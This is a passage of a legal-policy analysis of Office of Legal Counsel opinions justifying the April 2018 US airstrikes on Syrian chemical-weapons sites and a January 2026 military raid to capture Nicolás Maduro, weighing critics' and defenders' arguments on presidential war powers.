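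The administration's lawyers had written a memo on Trump's first strike on Syria. Protect Democracy, a watchdog group, sued for it and learned that it was unsigned, seven pages long and probably from the day of the strike, according to WRAL's *Trump Had Power to Attack Syria Without Congress, Justice Dept. Memo Says*, a *New York Times* report. The government's list of withheld documents, which Lawfare described, also included an OLC outline advising the attorney general on the strike's legality. In August 2018 a federal judge denied the group access to some of the documents, as Fogel reported in *Document* (2018). The judge found that officials' press statements did not match the memo's analysis closely enough to count as official acknowledgment of it, according to the Department of Justice's *Protect Democracy Project, Inc. v. DOD* (2018). By then Trump had ordered a second strike, and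 OLC had published a full opinion on it.

### Three targets and 105 missiles

According to the US government, Syrian forces attacked Douma, a suburb of Damascus, with chlorine and perhaps sarin on April 7, 2018, killing dozens of people and injuring hundreds. Trump promised on Twitter to respond. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis urged him to get approval from Congress first, but Trump wanted to act quickly and overruled him, according to *Mattis Wanted Congressional Approval Before Striking Syria. He Was Overruled* (Cooper, 2018). Mattis had more success keeping the operation small. Officials warned Trump that too aggressive a strike could start a wider war with Russia, which had troops at bases around Syria, and he settled for three targets away from those troops.

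The United States, Britain and France attacked on April 13, Washington time. General Kenneth McKenzie gave the figures at a Department of Defense (2018) briefing the next morning:

| Target | Use, according to the Pentagon | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Barzeh Research and Development Center, Damascus | Research, development, production and testing of chemical and biological weapons | 76, all American |
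| Him Shinshar storage facility, near Homs | Main location of equipment for making sarin | 22: nine American, eight British, five French |
| Him Shinshar bunker, about seven kilometers away | Equipment storage and a command post | 7, all French |

All 105 missiles landed within a minute or two of 4 a.m. Syrian time. Syria fired more than 40 air defense missiles, most of them after the last target had been hit. McKenzie said they shot down nothing, and he knew of no civilian casualties.

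Steven Engel set out the legal case on May 31 in the Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018). He wrote incorrectly that the United States had launched all 105 missiles from ships. It had launched 85, including 19 from two B-1 bombers. The mistake does not help his argument, since it overstates the American share of the strike. His statement that no US aircraft entered Syrian airspace could be true, because the bombers' missiles have a long range.

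The opinion records advice that OLC had given the White House counsel orally before the strike. Engel had to show what the president could reasonably expect beforehand, but much of the evidence he cited comes from Pentagon press briefings held after the strike. Readers therefore cannot separate what OLC knew on April 13 from what it learned once the operation had gone well, though this does not prove that the original advice was different.

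### Regional stability and humanitarian relief

Engel applied the two-part test from the Libya opinion. In his report to Congress on the second strike, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Syria* (2018), Trump had named three national interests: promoting regional stability, averting a worse humanitarian catastrophe, and deterring the use and proliferation of chemical weapons.

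Regional stability was the most familiar interest. Engel pointed to the five million Syrians who had fled to neighboring countries, the growth of ISIS, and the opening that the civil war had given Russia and Iran. Almost all of this damage came from the war as a whole, and the United States was not trying to change its course. Pentagon spokeswoman Dana White told reporters that the mission in Syria was to defeat ISIS and "not to be involved in the civil war." Engel's more relevant argument was that chemical weapons might spread from Syria to terrorist groups or fragile governments, or that other rulers might copy a tactic that seemed to work, but this largely repeats the third interest.

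To support the humanitarian interest, Engel cited Karl Thompson's 2014 opinion on Iraq, which was then unpublished. Thompson had written that this interest was enough at least when combined with protecting Americans or helping a partner. Engel left out that qualification, and neither condition applied in Syria. In some of Engel's other examples, such as the 1992 famine relief in Somalia and the airlift to Bosnia, US forces delivered aid or protected the people delivering it. Haiti in 1994 and Libya in 2011 were closer to Syria, since the presidents had cited atrocities or the danger of a catastrophe for civilians. But the Haiti plan was meant to remove the rulers responsible, and the Libya strikes were meant to hold back an advancing army. The missiles fired at Syria did neither, and could help civilians only by making future chemical attacks less likely.

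A reporter at the Pentagon briefing asked why the United States had responded to an attack that killed an estimated 45 people when the Syrian government kept killing civilians with conventional bombs. White did not explain the difference, but Engel did so indirectly in his opinion by arguing that chemical weapons are a humanitarian issue by their nature, even when they displace nobody. The type of weapon set this attack apart, so the case for the strike depended mainly on the interest in deterring chemical weapons.

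### Nonproliferation as a reason to use force

Engel was candid that this interest was new. He wrote that OLC knew of no earlier president who had relied on it, under domestic law, to justify military action. The only precedent he had was Trump's own strike of the year before. He argued instead that the interest was consistent with those earlier presidents had relied on, and supported it with evidence of long American opposition to chemical weapons:

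- The 1925 Geneva Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997. The first bans using chemical weapons, and the second also bans developing, producing and keeping them.
- President Franklin Roosevelt's 1943 warning to the Axis powers against using poison gas.
- A national emergency over proliferation that presidents had kept in force since 1990.
- The 2002 AUMF, in which Congress gave Iraq's chemical weapons as one reason for authorizing war.
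- Four Security Council resolutions from 2013 to 2016 that condemned chemical weapons in Syria or called their use there a threat to peace.

He added that the danger was growing. ISIS had used chemical weapons, and Russia had recently used a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Britain.

This evidence supports the undisputed point that the United States cares about chemical weapons. It gives much less support to the claim that a president may bomb another country over them without a vote in Congress. The treaties do not authorize their members to attack a country that violates them, and none of the resolutions Engel cited authorized the strikes. The 2002 AUMF fits his argument poorly, because in that case Congress decided whether a foreign government's weapons justified force. Engel had almost no presidential practice to cite, so he inferred a power to use force from a history of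 diplomacy and legislation.

*One More Thing About That New OLC Opinion on Syria* (2018), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, treats this interest as the most striking part of the opinion. Engel could have relied on the other two interests and kept within earlier practice, but he spent three pages on the third. The post also argues that he ignored a precedent against him. In 2013, after an earlier Syrian chemical attack, President Obama asked Congress to authorize strikes, did not get it to do so, and did not attack. If a president's uses of force help define his constitutional power, then his decisions to hold back for constitutional reasons should count too, because otherwise practice can only enlarge that power.

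Goldsmith (2018), in *The New OLC Opinion on Syria*, reads the same events differently. He notes that Obama said in August 2013 that he had authority to strike without Congress, though he chose to ask for its approval. Goldsmith also relies on the reporter Charlie Savage's account of a secret, undated and unsigned memo from Obama's senior national security lawyers. They advised that in a "hypothetical case" like Syria's, the president could cite an interest in impeding the use or proliferation of chemical weapons. They urged him to consider going to Congress but did not say he had to.

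The 2013 episode is too ambiguous to settle the matter for either side. Obama claimed the power to act without congressional approval but did not use it, and Syria's agreement to give up its chemical weapons, with Russia as guarantor, removed the immediate reason to strike. Even so, his restraint was at least as relevant to Engel's question as the Geneva Protocol, and an opinion that relies on historical practice should have addressed it.

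### An inquiry that does not weigh the interests

Engel also explained the purpose of the first part of the test more openly than his predecessors had. OLC sets out the president's reasons and compares them with reasons it accepted in earlier cases. It does not aim "to evaluate the worth of the interests at stake," which he called "a question more of policy than of law." Engel added that he would not expect any president to use force without a substantial basis for thinking it necessary to advance important national interests.

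Four days after the Justice Department released the opinion, Bradley and Goldsmith (2018) argued in *OLC's Meaningless 'National Interests' Test* that the test cannot rule anything out. Goldsmith had helped build the test, and had applied it himself in OLC's 2004 opinion on Haiti. They accept the use of historical practice, which they think might well show that presidents can act alone for particular purposes, such as rescuing Americans in danger. They object that OLC came to treat each past operation as an illustration of a general power to protect national interests, whatever those interests are.

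Bradley and Goldsmith then question how OLC could ever reject a president's claim that using force serves the national interest. OLC has no criteria for deciding which interests qualify, how many a president needs, or how strong they must be. Once it accepts an interest, that interest can be cited in the next case, and regional stability will be at stake almost any time a president wants to use force. OLC also lacks the information and the authority to contradict the president about what the country needs. Bradley and Goldsmith think it might reject an interest if overwhelming evidence showed that it was a pretext, but "probably not even then."

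A defender of OLC could reply that this modesty is proper, because lawyers have no special competence to decide whether deterring chemical attacks is worth the risk of a strike, and a stricter test would let them veto foreign policy. That is a fair point, but OLC's legal test leaves the question to the president. If the question is one of policy, Congress's constitutional power to declare war suggests that it should have some part in answering it.

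The Syria opinion supports the criticism, because the one interest with no basis in earlier practice met the first part of the test as easily as the others. Any real limit therefore has to come from the second part.

### Why the strike was not a war

Engel's wording gave Congress a larger role than Krass's had. She had written that the need for a vote before a war might limit the president. Engel wrote that the framers deliberately prevented presidents from starting a full-scale war alone, and that Congress's powers "oblige the President to seek congressional approval" before military action that would lead to one. But he described the decision reserved to Congress narrowly, as whether to commit the country to "a sustained, full-scale conflict with another Nation."

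Engel found some early judicial support for the distinction between war and lesser hostilities. In *Bas v. Tingy* (1800), which concerned naval fighting with France, the Supreme Court distinguished a war between two whole nations from an "imperfect war" limited in place and purpose. Engel acknowledged in a footnote that Congress had authorized the fighting with France by statute. The case therefore does not show that a president can start a limited war without congressional approval.

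Syria was an easy case by OLC's usual measures. Engel gave three reasons:

1. The plan involved no ground troops, so Congress would not find itself with an army already committed to a conflict.
2. The mission was narrow. Trump had chosen three targets in order to damage one weapons program, and he did not aim to take territory or remove Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad.
3. The operation would be short. It lasted several hours, including the flights that supported it, and the missiles struck within minutes.

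For comparison, Engel noted that the first phase of the Libya campaign had lasted more than a week and used over 600 missiles and precision bombs. He also again weighed the casualties US forces inflict, which Krass had neglected, and treated the precautions for civilians as evidence that the operation was limited. A later lawyer who follows this reasoning would have trouble approving a very destructive air campaign just because Americans were safe.

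The second and third reasons depend on treating the strike as a single night's operation. Engel wrote that the operation did not serve "an open-ended goal," but deterrence has no obvious end point. He acknowledged that the 2017 strike had failed to stop Syria's chemical attacks, and the US government had counted more than fifteen in one Damascus suburb since June 2017. During the 2018 strike, Trump said that the allies were "prepared to sustain this response" until Syria stopped. Engel instead quoted Mattis, who had said that "right now this is a one-time shot." Mattis also said at that briefing that any further action would depend on Assad (Department of Defense, *Briefing by Secretary Mattis on U.S. Strikes in Syria*).

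Mattis's forecast proved more accurate in the days that followed, and two brief strikes in a year are hard to call a war. OLC's reasoning still has the gap Thompson left in 2014. A president could bomb the same country every few months for the same purpose, and each strike would look short and narrow when OLC assessed it separately.

### The risk of a wider conflict

Engel wrote that OLC did not measure the operation "based solely upon the contours of the first strike" but also considered whether it could grow into a broader conflict with Syria or with allies such as Russia and Iran. Krass had discussed escalation mainly as a danger of sending ground troops. Engel discussed at some length how the other side might respond, which OLC had not done in any earlier published opinion.

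He started from the principle that some risk of escalation does not make an operation a war. OLC therefore considered how likely escalation was and what the military planned to do about it. Officials advised that it was unlikely, and OLC reviewed materials supporting that judgment. Engel then listed the precautions:

| Precaution | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Hitting only sites tied to the chemical weapons program | Showing Syria that the goal was not to overthrow its government |
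| Choosing targets and a time of night that put few civilians at risk | Making Syrian retaliation less likely |
| Choosing targets away from Russian forces | Avoiding Russian deaths that Moscow might avenge |
| Using the existing military channel with Russia | Keeping the two countries' aircraft from clashing by accident |

General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US officers had used their channel with the Russians to sort out airspace, as they did every day, but had not told them about the strike or its targets.

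The escalation analysis is the most valuable part of the opinion. A test based on danger to American crews is easiest to meet when the United States attacks from a distance, whereas an escalation test becomes harder to meet as the enemy or its allies become stronger. An escalation test can also cover a problem that a Just Security writer raised about North Korea, where a president might order a limited strike, well within past practice, that starts a much larger conflict. Martin Lederman, a law professor who had worked at OLC under Obama, praised Engel for emphasizing the low risk of escalation, according to WRAL. He also saw a "tension" between that emphasis and Engel's use of a conflict as large as the Korean War as a precedent.

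However, the analysis is thin on escalation, the most important point. Engel did not identify the officials who made the forecast, say how unlikely they thought escalation was, or mention any contrary evidence. He set no level of risk that would require a vote. He also considered how likely a wider conflict was but not how bad it would be, although a small chance of war with a nuclear-armed country may deserve more weight than a large chance of a skirmish with a weak one.

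Engel wrote little about Iran or the American troops in Syria. He named Iran as a possible opponent, but every precaution he described concerned Syria or Russia. About 2,000 US troops were in Syria fighting ISIS, within reach of Syrian forces and Iranian-backed militias. Engel mentioned these troops when he described the threat from ISIS but not when he discussed retaliation, although Dunford said that commanders had adjusted the troops' protection that night. Bradley and Goldsmith thought the presence of US and Russian forces arguably made the Syria strike more likely to escalate than the much larger operation in Libya.

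No retaliation followed, and Cooper offers some reason to think that careful planning helped prevent it. The missiles did not hit the Syrian units that US officials believed had carried out the Douma attack. She attributes this restraint to Mattis and his concern about Russia, and does not suggest that lawyers imposed it. A cautious plan was easier to justify under OLC's test, but there is no public evidence that the test would have stopped a reckless one.

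### Would Americans call it war?

Senator Tim Kaine rejected the second part of the test. In *Kaine Statement On Release Of DOJ Opinion On April 2018 Syria Airstrikes*, he asked whether there was "any doubt" that Americans would regard foreign missiles hitting targets on their soil as an act of war. He called the administration's position "nonsense." He objected more to the procedure than to bombing Assad, and recalled in *Kaine Statement On Military Strikes In Syria* that he had voted for military action against Syria in 2013.

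OLC would answer that an "act of war" is different from a "war in the constitutional sense." A country can be entitled to treat an attack as an act of war even if it decides not to fight back and the episode ends in an hour. On this view, Congress has to vote before the United States commits itself to a sustained conflict, but not before a single exchange of missiles. The distinction is coherent, and many years of small operations without a vote give it some support.

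Kaine's comparison is still hard to dismiss because, by Engel's own analysis, whether a strike stays limited depends partly on how the country it hits understands it. If the United States would probably answer an attack on a government research center near Washington with much greater force, then a president who orders such an attack on another country is relying on that country's weakness or restraint. Syria's weakness and Russia's decision not to act made this strike safer, but they are a poor basis for a general rule that missile attacks fall outside Congress's power.

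### How much was new

Goldsmith thought the alarm over the opinion was misplaced. He agreed that Engel's view of presidential power was extraordinarily broad, but said that it followed "straightforwardly" from Obama-era opinions. Krass had supplied the two-part test, Thompson had accepted the humanitarian interest, and the secret memo had suggested an interest related to chemical weapons. The strike was also far smaller than the Libya campaign. Engel did not even rely on the much broader theories of presidential war powers that OLC had adopted early in George W. Bush's presidency and never withdrawn.

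Goldsmith is right about the framework, and his account usefully corrects the idea that the opinion was peculiar to Trump. But he gives the secret Obama-era documents too much weight. Practice becomes a gloss on the Constitution only if Congress knows about it and accepts it, and Congress could not accept a legal theory it had never seen. The memo on Syria was also hypothetical, and Obama never acted on it. Engel's opinion was published by the office whose advice binds the executive branch, and it concerned an operation that took place.

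The Syria opinion also went further than the earlier ones on its facts, because OLC treated neither Security Council authorization nor a danger to Americans as necessary. OLC had relied on Security Council decisions for Somalia and Libya, and on NATO's commitments for Bosnia. No Security Council resolution authorized the Syria strikes, and Engel did not discuss whether they violated the UN Charter. He also did not rely on any danger to Americans, though OLC has always regarded protecting them as the central interest. Presidents had acted without one or the other before, most notably in the 1999 Kosovo campaign, which had neither, but OLC had not published an opinion justifying the start of that campaign under Article II.

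The targets also changed. The 2017 strike hit the airfield that launched the chemical attack, while the 2018 strike was aimed at Syria's capacity to make such weapons. Dunford said that Syria would lose "years of research and development data," along with specialized equipment and costly ingredients. McKenzie conceded that part of the program survived. OLC had now approved an airstrike on a state laboratory to stop a government from developing something dangerous, which makes the opinion an obvious precedent for a strike on a foreign AI facility.

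It is uncertain how far that approval extends. *One More Thing About That New OLC Opinion on Syria* points out that a reader can easily substitute "nuclear" for "chemical" and apply the opinion to North Korea or Iran, neither of which had used a nuclear weapon. Engel's argument was about proliferation as well as use, and the emergency declarations he cited cover all weapons of mass destruction. A cautious lawyer could answer that Syria had repeatedly gassed civilians with weapons that treaties forbid, and that Engel's conclusion refers to facilities supporting "the regime's use of chemical weapons." This narrower reading is the better account of what OLC decided in 2018. But Engel never wrote that prior use was required, and his approach to national interests gives a later lawyer little reason to add that requirement.

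## Venezuela, January 2026: ground forces and the capture of a head of state

In December 2025, the head of OLC, T. Elliot Gaiser, approved a plan to land troops in Venezuela's capital and bring its president, Nicolás Maduro, to the United States for trial. He applied the same two-part test that Steven Engel, an earlier head of the office, had used for the 2018 Syria strike. Engel had found that strike easy to approve partly because it involved no ground troops and left Syria's president in power.

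Officials briefed the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) on the plan on December 22, and Gaiser signed its opinion, *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), the next day. The National Security Council's legal adviser had asked whether, "consistent with domestic law," the president could order the military to help law enforcement remove Maduro by force. Gaiser wrote that OLC had already said yes orally.

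The raid took place early on January 3, 2026. *U.S. Was Primed To Destroy Three Venezuelan Airfields* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that about 150 aircraft took part. Helicopters carried some 200 special operations troops to Fort Tiuna, a military base in Caracas where Maduro spent much of his time, while other aircraft attacked Venezuelan air defenses. US forces killed between 75 and 100 people, including 32 Cuban military officers. At least seven Americans were wounded, but none died.

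The troops also seized Maduro's wife, Cilia Flores, who was not a target in the plan OLC reviewed. The couple appeared in a New York court on drug and weapons conspiracy charges, and Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president (Anderson 2026, *The Law of Deposing Nicolás Maduro*).

The Justice Department released a heavily redacted copy of the opinion on January 13 (Pompilio 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) posted it in its online reading room, with a general warning that some documents there may not reflect the office's current views. The public could read part of OLC's reasoning ten days after the raid, while the office's opinion on the boat strikes is still secret.

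### An arrest by the military

Gaiser treated the operation as an arrest with military support. He wrote that the president has "inherent constitutional power to authorize law enforcement activities," including the arrest of fugitives abroad, and that troops had helped with such arrests before. *Legal Issues Raised by Jan. 3 Venezuela Action* (Sowles, 2026), an article for the Church of the Brethren, lists Gaiser's three examples: an al-Qaeda member accused of taking part in the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa, and Ahmed Abu Khatallah and Mustafa al-Imam, whom the United States held responsible for the attack on its diplomats in Benghazi, Libya. None of these men led a country, and Sowles notes that none of the captures involved fighter jets.

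Gaiser could not find a statute that fit. He considered laws on transporting terrorism suspects, but prosecutors had not charged Maduro with the crimes those laws cover, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*. He also acknowledged there was "no established, independent test" for using the military to support law enforcement abroad under Article II alone. He therefore returned to the two-part test.

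The law enforcement rationale has limits. Anderson argues that a president enforcing the law must still respect the powers that the Constitution gives to others. For instance, he could not take over Congress's power to regulate foreign commerce by calling a trade measure law enforcement. Gaiser's approach is consistent with this, because he still asked whether the raid would be a war. The planned arrest gave the president a reason to use force, but his authority to do so had to come from his general power to use the military.

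The arrest rationale narrowed the legal question. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?*, written before the opinion's release, points out that OLC answers only what the White House asks, using facts the White House supplies. By January 7 Trump was talking about rebuilding Venezuela "in a very profitable way" and taking its oil. His administration was also working with senior officials whom the article describes as directly implicated in the same trafficking as Maduro. Arresting Maduro may well have been one of Trump's aims, but an opinion about an arrest does not justify using force to control a country's oil.

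### The interests and the evidence for them

Gaiser cited the severity of the charges against Maduro, his alleged ties to Iran and to the Lebanese militant group Hezbollah, and his access to significant weapons. He argued that the FBI would certainly fail if it attempted the arrest alone. OLC had been told to assume that Maduro had "as many as 200 armed guards in a literal fort" and that another country had sent and armed them, according to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026).

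He also suggested that force might be necessary to protect civilians, citing reports of hunger, torture and child labor in Venezuela. He argued that Maduro's control of a national army made him a greater threat to "regional stability" than an ordinary criminal could be.

Gaiser was candid about the gaps in the evidence, which Just Security sets out in detail:

- US intelligence agencies had "difficulty corroborating" reports that Maduro personally directed drug trafficking. Gaiser cited two government reports to suggest that Maduro could be described as the leader of the Cartel de los Soles, an alleged network of corrupt officers. Neither listed Maduro among its important members, and one named somebody else as its leader.
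- OLC had seen no intelligence that weapons in Venezuela would "imminently be used to attack the United States."
- Military commanders had not advised that Maduro's actions were "a direct or imminent threat to U.S. forces," so OLC did not think they justified an attack on Venezuela itself.
- Maduro had flown aircraft close to US ships and moved troops to the Colombian border, but only after the US Navy had begun its own buildup nearby.

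These admissions did not change the result, because OLC does not weigh the interests a president claims, as Engel had acknowledged in 2018. Sowles points out that Gaiser also did not explain how seizing Maduro would relieve hunger or stop torture.

One of Gaiser's arguments is circular. He wrote that a failed arrest would lead Maduro to retaliate and destabilize the region, and treated this as a reason to involve the military. But that danger would arise only if the United States tried to arrest Maduro. Gaiser's argument about the guards is better. If the president may order the arrest at all, it makes sense to send people who can survive it, though strong resistance also makes an operation look more like a war.

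### Ground troops, bombing and regime change

Gaiser began the second half of the test by conceding that the plan involved "boots on the ground," the type of force "most likely to require congressional approval." He acknowledged that ground troops are hard to withdraw and can draw the country into a wider conflict. But he wrote that their presence was "not dispositive" and considered other factors, several of which also pointed toward war.

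US aircraft would bomb air defenses before the troops arrived, and OLC had treated preparatory bombardment as a sign of war. Gaiser answered that the planned bombing fell well short of the Libya campaign, which OLC had approved in 2011.

Just Security objects that Gaiser relied only on the parts of each precedent that supported using force. OLC had approved ground troops in Haiti partly because there would be no bombardment, and had approved bombing in Libya partly because no invasion would follow. The Venezuela plan included both bombing and ground troops. Gaiser could reply that OLC has never treated a single factor as decisive, and that the bombing would last hours instead of weeks. That is a fair reading of the test, but under it the limits in earlier opinions need not restrict later ones.

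OLC also expected the troops to have to fight their way to their target, whereas violence had been only a possibility when it approved the deployments to Haiti and Bosnia. Gaiser wrote that there might be "as many as 75 anti-aircraft battery sites" on the way to Fort Tiuna, along with weapons that could shoot down the helicopters. Intelligence officials doubted that Maduro could mount significant resistance, and some questioned the Venezuelan army's loyalty. But nobody had suggested that the forces inside the fort would do anything "other than go down fighting."

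Gaiser wrote that even the loss of the entire strike force would probably not amount to the "sustained casualties" of a war in the constitutional sense. For comparison, he cited 40,934 US casualties in Vietnam and 4,432 in Iraq after 2003. The deaths of all 200 or so troops who landed at the fort would have equaled about half of one percent of his Vietnam figure.

The comparison has some logic, because OLC's test concerns prolonged conflicts, and a one-night disaster is not prolonged. But Gaiser compared the expected toll of an operation before it began with the final toll of two long wars. As Sowles notes, US involvement in Vietnam began with advisers, and nobody expected tens of thousands of deaths. An estimate made then would easily have passed his test. His figures also exclude foreign deaths, which Engel had weighed in 2018.

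The last contrary factor was regime change. OLC had repeatedly approved strikes because the president was not trying to remove a government, an open-ended goal that suggests a long conflict. Gaiser acknowledged that critics would raise this and that a change of regime was "an inevitable consequence of a successful operation." He replied that the answer ultimately depended on how likely "substantial and sustained hostilities" were.

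Most of Maduro's government stayed in office, so the raid caused less upheaval than Gaiser had assumed. That supports his prediction of a short operation but weakens the case that the raid was meant to enforce the law.

Gaiser accepted that the plan involved most of the features OLC associates with war. He treated each as evidence of whether a longer conflict might follow, so his conclusion depended on the risk of escalation.

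### The missing contingency plans

Gaiser called the question of whether the raid would "lead to war" the "most difficult part of the analysis." He thought heavy American losses might push the president into a larger fight, or Maduro's removal might cause unrest that US troops would have to control.

On the first, Gaiser declined to speculate about how a president would respond to such losses. But officials had assured OLC that the government had "no contingency plan" for a large, prolonged operation that would count as war, and no plan for US forces to occupy Venezuela if there was unrest. From this "assessment of U.S. intentions," he concluded that "we do not currently plan any action that would amount to a constitutional war."

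Just Security calls this the "not war by virtue of not planning" theory and contrasts it with earlier opinions in which planning helped the president. In 2018, Engel cited the military's precautions against Syrian or Russian retaliation as a factor in favor of the strike. The Justice Department's 1994 opinion on Haiti relied partly on a law that asked the president to report in advance that he had taken steps to keep US troops safe and had identified an exit strategy. Under Gaiser's reasoning, an official who wants approval has an incentive not to plan for the worst, or at least not to tell OLC about such a plan.

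This criticism is right about the incentive but overstates the contrast. The assurances covered only plans for a larger war and an occupation, not plans to rescue a downed crew or get the troops out. Gaiser's opinion also contains precautions similar to Engel's, which aimed to stop a conflict from growing. The troops would attack at 1 a.m. on a date when many Venezuelan soldiers were on leave, and aircraft would destroy three airfields only if fighters seemed to be gathering there. OLC also has good reason to ask about plans for a larger war, because its test concerns the conflict that a president anticipates, and a president who has prepared an occupation anticipates a larger conflict than one who has not.

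The weakness in this reasoning is that a government can intend to avoid a larger war and still be likely to end up fighting one. Engel had at least relied on officials' judgment that escalation was unlikely. AP reports that the lawyers also considered an all-out war over Venezuela unlikely, but the passages on heavy losses and unrest rely on the absence of plans. If Venezuelan forces had killed or captured dozens of Americans in Caracas, Trump would have had to decide within hours whether to send more troops. The lack of a plan would not have made him less likely to send them, and it might have made his decision worse.

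Trump's conduct after the raid shows how little the assurances restricted him. He said the United States would "run" Venezuela and threatened a "second wave" of attacks, which could have included ground troops. His statement about running Venezuela did not contradict the assurance about an occupation, because he intended to exert control through Rodríguez and pressure on oil exports. But he threatened a larger operation less than two weeks after officials had told OLC that no plan for one existed. He may have been improvising, which is a reason not to treat the absence of a plan as a limit.

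### What the president could decide

In earlier opinions, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had deferred to the president about the national interest but had generally decided for itself whether an operation would amount to a war. In 2011, OLC wrote of Libya that prior congressional approval "was not constitutionally required." In its 2018 opinion on Syria, it advised that the expected hostilities "would not rise to the level of a war."

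Gaiser wrote that the president "could reasonably conclude", and elsewhere that he "likely could conclude", that the Venezuela raid would not be a war. KEYT, a California broadcaster, also quotes him as writing that the president "could reasonably make the determinations necessary" to order the operation. According to Just Security, the lawyers had declined to decide for themselves whether the raid was constitutional.

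The change is less abrupt than this suggests. In the 2020 memo on the Soleimani strike, Engel had asked what the president could reasonably expect. Before the Venezuela opinion came out, Anderson described both halves of OLC's test as determinations for the president. Gaiser also gave his own conclusion in places, as in his sentence about not currently planning a war.

Still, the wording matters because one judgment is factual and the other is legal. OLC has good reason to defer to the president and his advisers on factual forecasts, such as whether Venezuelan forces will fight. But how much expected fighting counts as war is a legal question, and the answer determines when the president needs Congress's approval. If OLC asks only whether a president could reasonably answer that question in his own favor, he will need approval only in extreme cases.

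Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, also criticizes the quality of the research. He uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean statements made without regard for their truth. Gaiser said that the Constitution defines the president's authority, but to support the test he cited only OLC's opinions on Libya and Syria. Maurer also thinks the single day between the briefing and the signature suggests haste.

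Both points have limits, because OLC's rules give great weight to its past opinions and Maurer accepts that there may have been earlier briefings. He also credits Gaiser for disclosing counterarguments. But the opinion extended precedent to ground combat, so it needed to explain why the precedents applied there.

### Barr's 1989 opinion and the duty to execute the laws

Gaiser accepted that the raid would be a use of force and would "constitute an armed conflict under international law." The UN Charter, which the United States has ratified, forbids force against another state except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Gaiser did not decide whether the raid would violate the Charter. He wrote that international law "does not restrict the President as a matter of domestic law," quoting a 2002 OLC memo and citing a 1989 opinion that William Barr signed as head of the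 office.

Barr's opinion reversed an earlier one. OLC had concluded in 1980 that the FBI could not seize a fugitive in a foreign country without that country's consent, and had warned that agents who tried might face extradition for kidnapping. Nine years later, with arrests in Panama under consideration, Barr reached the opposite conclusion. As Sowles describes it, his argument about the Charter had three steps:

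1. Article 2(4), the Charter's rule against force, does not expressly prohibit law enforcement abroad.
2. Even if it does, it is not "self-executing," meaning that courts cannot apply it unless Congress passes a law to carry it out.
3. Whether to follow such a treaty is therefore a political question for the president and Congress, so a president acting within his constitutional or statutory powers may order an arrest that violates it.

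Critics reply that the third step does not follow. Article II requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed," and Article VI makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land." A rule can bind an official even if nobody can enforce it in court. Sowles adds that the two cases Barr cited, *Pauling v. McElroy* and *Sei Fujii v. California*, concerned private people claiming rights under other parts of the Charter. Neither court held that the president may ignore the ban on force. She also suggests that Article 2(4) might be self-executing, since it states a definite command.

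Barr's position has some support in *Medellín v. Texas*, which Michael Glennon had cited against the Libya opinion. If Glennon is right that the Charter has no domestic force of its own, courts will not stop a president who violates it. But the critics still have the better argument about the president's duty to execute the laws, because the Constitution lists treaties alongside statutes and does not exempt him from treaties that courts cannot apply.

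OLC has also used the UN Charter selectively, treating international law as support for a president's decision to use force but not as a limit on it. In 2011 Caroline Krass cited the credibility of the Security Council, which the Charter created, as a reason for bombing Libya without a vote in Congress. Gaiser treated the Charter's limit on force as irrelevant to the president's power.

Gaiser also extended Barr's 1989 opinion beyond its original setting. Barr was writing about FBI agents making arrests, and Maurer notes that Gaiser did not explain why the same reasoning covers special operations forces supported by a fleet of aircraft. Anderson reports that scholars have long criticized the opinion, but the Justice Department has neither withdrawn nor narrowed it.

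Some who were more sympathetic to the raid thought OLC should have made a case for it under international law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* suggests a self-defense argument modeled on the Obama administration's justification for drone strikes, which relied on the claim that some governments were "unwilling or unable" to deal with terrorists on their territory. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, claimed self-defense after the raid, but OLC would have had trouble supporting him because Gaiser had written that commanders did not regard Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat.

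### The case for the raid

A White House official told CNN that the operation was a lawful "rendition" of a longtime fugitive who led a terrorist organization (*Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn't constrained by US or international law*, 2026). Trump wrote in his January 5 report to Congress that troops had been necessary because the Justice Department expected Maduro to resist with "extreme violence." He cited the clause requiring him to execute the laws, which critics also cite against him.

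The America First Policy Institute's *Military Action and Venezuela* argues more broadly that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war but lets presidents use military force short of a full-scale war to protect national interests, as they have done since the founding. On this view, the raid was a limited action that the Constitution allows. The fighting ended within hours, the troops left, and no American died.

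Past practice gives this argument some force. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush invaded Panama without a vote in Congress and captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega, whom US prosecutors had also charged with drug trafficking. That operation was much larger than the Venezuela raid but easier to defend in one respect, because Bush's administration could cite the consent of the government Noriega had ousted. The Trump administration apparently did not seek similar consent from the Venezuelan opposition, although the United States had recognized it as the legitimate government.

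Jack Goldsmith thought it "would not be terribly hard" for the Justice Department to justify the raid, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prof. Jack Goldsmith (Harvard Law) "On the Legality of the Venezuela Invasion"* (2026). He was describing what OLC's precedents allow, and he stressed that this did not make the raid lawful. Anderson likewise concluded that the raid "colorably falls within" the power the executive branch claims. If they are right, the main problem is the precedents, and a more careful lawyer than Gaiser might have reached the same result.

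Secrecy was a good reason for Trump to avoid a public vote in Congress, but it does not explain why he could not tell a few congressional leaders about an operation his administration had been preparing for weeks. Gaiser wrote that the mission's success would "depend on surprise," and a public debate would have warned Maduro. The War Powers Resolution still requires the president to consult Congress before hostilities "in every possible instance." The House committee that wrote this provision thought consultation would be impossible only in extreme cases, such as a nuclear missile attack. Republican leaders said they had received no notice of the raid.

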